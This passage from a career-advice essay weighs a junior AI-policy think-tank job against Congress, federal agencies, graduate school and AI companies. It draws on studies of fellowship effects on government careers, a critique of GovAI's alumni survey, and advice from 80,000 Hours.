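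In the year after the programme ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap then narrowed, but The People Lab still found a statistically significant difference eight years after the programme started, or about six years after a two-year placement would have finished. Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, seven points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting, and six points more likely to work elsewhere in the private sector. The gap in government jobs was therefore not simply due to fellows being more likely to have a job of any kind or less likely to be studying.

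57% of the finalists who didn't become fellows also worked in government in the following years. A list of the agencies they joined might have looked impressive, even though the programmes hadn't placed these finalists there.

Some of the 30 points could still be a selection effect. Finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows Program had passed the selection but still needed an agency to appoint them, so the non-fellows from that programme were probably people whom no agency hired or who turned the agencies down. Someone who chose a consulting firm over a federal post may have become less interested in government since applying. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences in motivation, but it can't remove a change that happens between applying and starting work.

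An older study found a smaller gap after a much shorter programme. In *The Impact of the Rappaport Public Policy Fellows Program on Career Trajectories*, Glaeser, Luberoff and colleagues (2011) looked at graduate students who had spent a summer working for a public body, usually state or local, in the Boston area. Of the 102 former fellows in work, 41 (40.2%) were in government, compared with 24 of 91 finalists who did not get the fellowship (26.4%). At the finalists' rate, about 27 of the fellows would have been in government anyway, so the fellowship may account for the other 14 over 11 years.

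Finalists were more likely to work at nonprofits, which accounted for about two-thirds of that gap. So the fellowship may have moved some people from one kind of public-interest work to another, which matters to a government short of staff but is a smaller gain for society.

Glaeser and colleagues were evaluating a programme that their own institute ran. They acknowledged that the selection committee didn't choose fellows at random, and that they couldn't trace 29 of the 148 unsuccessful finalists, while they lost track of two fellows. They suspected that most of the missing finalists worked in the private sector or outside Boston. If so, the true gap was larger than the one they reported.

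### Why this only partly applies to think tanks

Both studies concern people who worked in government during the programme, whereas a research analyst at CSET works outside it. This matters a lot because a fellow who finishes 18 months at an agency already knows the office and has colleagues there who want to keep them. Some programmes also let the agency hire the fellow directly. The People Lab cites an average of 98 days for an ordinary federal hire, more than twice as long as in the private sector.

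Elizabeth Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that the problem seemed to be access more than motivation, since the fellowships attract far more applicants than they can take. If fellowships work mainly by getting people past a slow and confusing hiring process, a think-tank job lacks their main benefit, because the analyst still has to go through that process like everyone else, though with a better CV.

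But Linos also mentioned the prestige of a fellowship and the support cohort members give each other. GovAI and Horizon offer both. The study couldn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the 30 points a think tank could reproduce. The result applies best to people on government placements, such as Horizon's more experienced fellows and think-tank staff on IPA assignments, and much less well to Horizon's junior fellows.

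If people tend to stay in the sector where they start, a first job at a think tank could also make a later government career less likely than a first job in government would. The finalists' moves into universities and consulting are consistent with this, but the researchers didn't test it for think tanks.

Placing someone in government doesn't guarantee that they stay. Sarah Schacht studied three programmes that brought people into public-interest technology, including Code for America and the Presidential Innovation Fellows. According to FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*, she concluded that they needed to do more to keep their graduates in government.

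### What GovAI's alumni think it did for them

GovAI says respondents to its last alumni survey reported that their time there had increased the impact they would have on AI governance by around 40%. About 90% of fellowship participants also said the fellowship was much more valuable for their long-term careers than what they would otherwise have done.

The second question is a good one because it compares a person's impact with what they would have achieved without GovAI. The 40% figure is also more modest than it sounds. Someone who would have achieved 100 units of impact without GovAI now expects to achieve 140, so by their own estimate about 71% of the total would have happened anyway.

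Both figures are still weak evidence, because GovAI doesn't say how many people answered the survey or what share of alumni they were. It has hundreds of alumni, so a low response rate could change the result a lot. For example, if 100 of 300 alumni replied and gave an average of 40%, while the other 200 would have said 10%, the average for everyone would be 20%. People who have left AI governance are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, although some very successful alumni may also be too busy.

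Even respondents who try to answer honestly will find the question hard, because impact has no agreed unit, most of it lies in the future, and they have to imagine a career they never had. A fellow who met a future employer at a GovAI event may give GovAI all the credit and forget that they were also applying to IAPS. Alumni also have reasons to answer favorably, since GovAI's staff recommend candidates for outside jobs and continue to help alumni with their careers. A mean of 40% could also come from a few people who answered 300% and a majority who gave very low figures.

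Surveying only alumni can't show what would have happened to them elsewhere. GovAI could get much closer to an answer by adding the finalists it interviewed and rejected to its recently built alumni career database. It already has their names and could look up their jobs without asking anyone to estimate their own impact. Roughly 60% of alumni are in longer-term AI governance roles after a year, which would be impressive if only 20% of rejected finalists had such roles, but much less so if 55% did.

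### Five first jobs compared

For most applicants, the alternative to a junior think tank job is their next-best offer. The most detailed recent comparison comes from 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want their careers to reduce large-scale risks. Its advice is biased because it judges jobs mainly by how much they could help make advanced AI safer, and because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports GovAI and paid for most of CSET.

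The table combines advice from 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* and *AI policy in the US government* with think-tank pay from 2025 and 2026 job notices. It describes typical jobs, and individual offices vary a lot.

| First step | What people learn | Pay | Range of exposure | Moving on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | Research, writing and one subject in depth | About $55,000–$80,000 in Washington | Researchers, journalists and some officials | Often to Congress, graduate school or another think tank |
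| Congressional office | How laws and deals are made | Low at first, more reasonable for senior staff | Many subjects and people at once | Employers across Washington value it, but usually within one party |
| Federal agency | How rules and programmes work in practice | Set by grade, and a graduate degree can mean a higher one | Often one programme in depth | Easiest within government; promotion is slow |
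| Graduate school | Theory, methods and a specialism | Usually a cost for a master's; often a stipend for a doctorate | Depends on the city and on internships | Helps with senior jobs |
| AI company | How companies build, test and release models | Usually the highest | One company, seen from inside | Shows AI expertise, but government pays less |

A job in Congress is the strongest alternative to a think tank role for someone with a bachelor's degree. Most jobs there require few formal credentials, and a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. 80,000 Hours thinks that three years as a congressional staffer often shows deeper practical knowledge of policy than three years at a think tank. It offers no data, but the reasoning is plausible: staffers may handle half a dozen subjects, deal with lobbyists and other offices every day, and see which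 arguments change a vote.

Congressional staffers work long hours and have little control over their subjects. According to 80,000 Hours, they often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, compared with 40 to 60 at a think tank. A new staffer interested in AI may spend most of the week on farming or veterans' issues, or answering the phone. Staffers also almost always have to choose a party, and switching later is rare.

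A **federal agency** teaches things that think tanks can't, such as how an export rule gets written and enforced. But 80,000 Hours advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. An older 80,000 Hours article, *Working in US AI policy* (2019), used a deliberately simple model to roughly estimate that the average federal employee in Washington would spend about 6% of a career, or less than two and a half years out of 40, in the Senior Executive Service, the top layer of the civil service. Most would never get there.

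This advice suits people who want influence over AI soon. It is less persuasive for someone who would be happy with useful mid-level work, or who has an offer from one of the few offices that deal with AI chips or test AI models. A security clearance gained in an agency also helps a person compete for other jobs that need one.

The value of **graduate school** depends on the degree. A policy master's is particularly useful in Washington, where an advanced degree is required or strongly preferred for many senior jobs. A doctorate can take six years or more, and 80,000 Hours generally thinks it isn't worth the time for a policy career. Its exceptions are people who have already started one, want research-heavy jobs, or are aiming for particular government posts where a doctorate is valued.

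A think-tank job before graduate school can help with admission, since it provides research experience, references and perhaps a joint publication. It also lets people find out whether they like policy research before they borrow money to study it. Someone who is sure they want to be an academic, and can already get into a good doctoral programme, has little reason to delay starting it.

A job at an **AI company** can give people technical knowledge that few others in Washington have. 80,000 Hours thinks this experience is often more valuable than a generic policy background. The main limitation of starting there is that a newcomer learns how people at only one company think. Someone who later wants to advise Congress on regulating that company will also have to explain having worked there.

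### Going straight into government

People who go straight into government start learning its processes at once. 80,000 Hours argues that carrying out policy well is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas, and gives the opioid crisis as an example. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl had become the bigger problem, and deaths kept rising through 2022. AI may change faster than the drug market did, so government will need people who notice when a rule no longer fits.

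Fast AI progress strengthens this case. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours suggested that people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should work on AI earlier and avoid long preparation. On that timeline, those decisions would fall between late 2028 and late 2030. A graduate who joined a think tank in mid-2027 and stayed for three years would leave in mid-2030. If they then needed two or three years in Congress to reach an influential role, they would get there in 2032 or 2033. A classmate who went straight to Congress could have such a role by 2029 or 2030.

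For people in a hurry, 80,000 Hours recommends congressional jobs, fellowships such as Horizon's and TechCongress's, and short or part-time master's degrees. It also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy. The field is small, and few people in it have both technical and policy knowledge.

The People Lab's results add some support, since they show that an early government placement can affect where people work for years afterwards. Someone who plans to try government later may find that a mortgage, a specialism or a better-paid offer has made the move harder.

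The calculation about dates is less solid than it looks. It assumes that researchers contribute nothing until they leave the think tank and that they then start again at the bottom, though three years of work on export controls might get them a more senior job in Congress. Nobody knows when the decisions will come, either. 80,000 Hours says that gaining some broad experience is often still worthwhile unless someone is confident that AI will match people at most work by 2027.

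The government route is closed to many people because most federal jobs require US citizenship. It can also close without warning, as it did for Jenn Kauffman, a semifinalist for the Presidential Management Fellows Program who was waiting for a decision when the federal layoffs began in early 2025 (Fortune, *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows*, 2025). Those who get in may join an unhappy workplace. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found that the 2025 personnel reforms led to a lasting fall in federal employment, staff engagement and job satisfaction. Congress, which hires separately, looks like the better option for many people who want to start in government now.

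### Starting at a think tank

A think tank can also be a good first step if it builds expertise sooner, because when a crisis puts a subject on the agenda, officials turn to people who already understand it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, too short a time for anyone to learn surveillance law. When COVID-19 arrived, long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers.

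CSET is the best example in AI. Its researchers began studying export controls on AI hardware when few policymakers were interested, so they had work ready when the government started asking for it. A junior researcher who joined CSET in 2019 was useful sooner than a congressional staffer who spent those years answering constituents' letters, even if the staffer learned more about politics.

In February 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* advised beginners to put broad experience and contacts before specialisation, since most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI. But it said that people who expect decisions about AI to come early should specialise in it sooner. An AI policy think tank is one of the few places where a beginner can do some of each, because the work is about AI and many of the people they meet work in government.

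A think tank is also a safer place to make mistakes than government. 80,000 Hours points out that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report. A first-year analyst who misreads a dataset may embarrass the organisation, but reviewers may catch the mistake and nobody has to follow the report. Junior officials have supervisors too, but a mistake their supervisors miss can end up in a rule.

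80,000 Hours now calls junior think-tank jobs particularly good preparation for Congress or the executive branch because they let people build expertise, publish and meet others in Washington without necessarily joining a party. Its older guide to think tanks listed as an open question whether they were a better early step towards government than the civil service. The newer advice answers that question, but it relies on the judgement of 80,000 Hours' advisers and doesn't compare the careers of people who took each path.

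The biggest doubt is whether the research does any good in the meantime. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* reports that several experts warn that much AI governance work may prove useless. A junior researcher can write clear, careful reports for three years without learning whether any official wanted them. That is a reason to choose an employer that takes junior staff to briefings, and to start looking for government work before the contract ends.

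Someone with an offer from a congressional committee that is writing AI legislation should probably take it, if they are comfortable working for that party. The think tank job looks better when the alternative is a low-level agency job far from AI, or when the applicant isn't a US citizen. The think tank job also adds more for a new graduate with no publications or contacts than for someone with a policy master's and two research internships, because a third research post mostly repeats what the earlier ones taught.
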